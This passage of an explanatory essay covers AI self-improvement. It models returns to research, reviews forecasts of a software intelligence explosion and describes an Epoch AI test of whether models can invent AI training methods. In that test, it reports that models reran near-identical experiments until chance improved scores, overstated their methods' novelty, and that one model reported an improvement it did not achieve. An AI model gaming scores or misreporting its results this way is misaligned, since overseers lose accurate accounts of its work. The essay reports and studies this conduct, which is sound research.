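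Whether it compounds depends on the returns to research, which are easier to study in software than in the fossil record. In 2025, Davidson and his colleagues at the research group Forethought modelled what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the stock of computers stayed the same. The most important number in their models is *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. It plays the same role as the power of *E* in the earlier table of stalls and breakthroughs.

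If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. Suppose the first takes two months and *r* stays the same:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | About 4 |
| 1 | The same | 6 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 9 |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | No limit, in theory, after about 10 months |

When *r* is near 1, the difference between speeding up and slowing down is modest at first. A system with an *r* of 0.8 would still become about 20 times better in a year. A stall and a breakthrough are mathematically distinct, but people living through the first months might not be able to tell which one was happening.

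In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden considered values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and assumed that *r* falls as software approaches its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress happening in that time. Ten years of progress in under a year would resemble the ten-year jumps in AI Impacts' survey, but would consist of many small steps.

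These estimates have little data behind them. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate depends on less certain assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. For instance, if a million excellent AI researchers had to share the same computers, most of them might spend their time waiting to test their ideas, and Forethought's models would then overstate the speed of an intelligence explosion.

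### A test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI can do the whole job of AI R&D. Epoch AI chose a training method that human researchers had recently published and that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen. It gave each model 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access, and asked it to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

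Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent without counting how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated how new and useful their methods were. Sol's small gain seems to have come from techniques it had already learned.

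Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read about the human method during training. Astra did best of all by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of a new idea and carrying out a known one.

This is a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models did far better on it than models from a year earlier would have. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected the results. A scientist who gets an experiment to work but misjudges what it shows can't safely build on it. Byrnes emphasised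 this weakness when he wrote about AI learning on its own.

These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because people there can choose the questions and discard the bad answers. Yudkowsky predicted that self-improving systems would either stall or break through. On the Epoch AI test, models working alone stalled. But in ordinary use, people and AI together have been making faster progress for about a year without a breakthrough, which is the middle range that Yudkowsky expected to be narrow. This doesn't refute him, since he was predicting what an AI would do by itself, but it suggests that the first self-improving system will have precedents.

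### Smooth progress before a threshold

Gradual automation could still end abruptly. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − f)

If AI does half the work, research is twice as fast. At 90 per cent it is ten times as fast, which is about the speed-up in Cotra's calculation, and at 99 per cent it is a hundred times as fast. Automating the last tenth of the work therefore adds more speed than automating all the rest. If that tenth consists of choosing good questions and recognising good answers, AI could improve steadily at everything else for years before research sped up very suddenly. A shortage of computers for experiments would soften the change, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

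Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept every smooth trend described above, just as they accept that the design of hominin brains changed gradually. This reply is sound, but they could give it just as well after any amount of smooth progress, so it needs some limit.

A long run of smooth progress can be good evidence against a threshold that would produce a jump, without being a reason to think the next model is safer than the last. As a rough illustration, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that such a threshold lies within the next 20 doublings of AI's ability, and that it is equally likely to be at any of them. After ten doublings without a jump, the probability that there is a threshold falls to 33 per cent. But the chance that it comes at the next doubling rises from 2.5 to 3.3 per cent, because fewer doublings are left where it could be.
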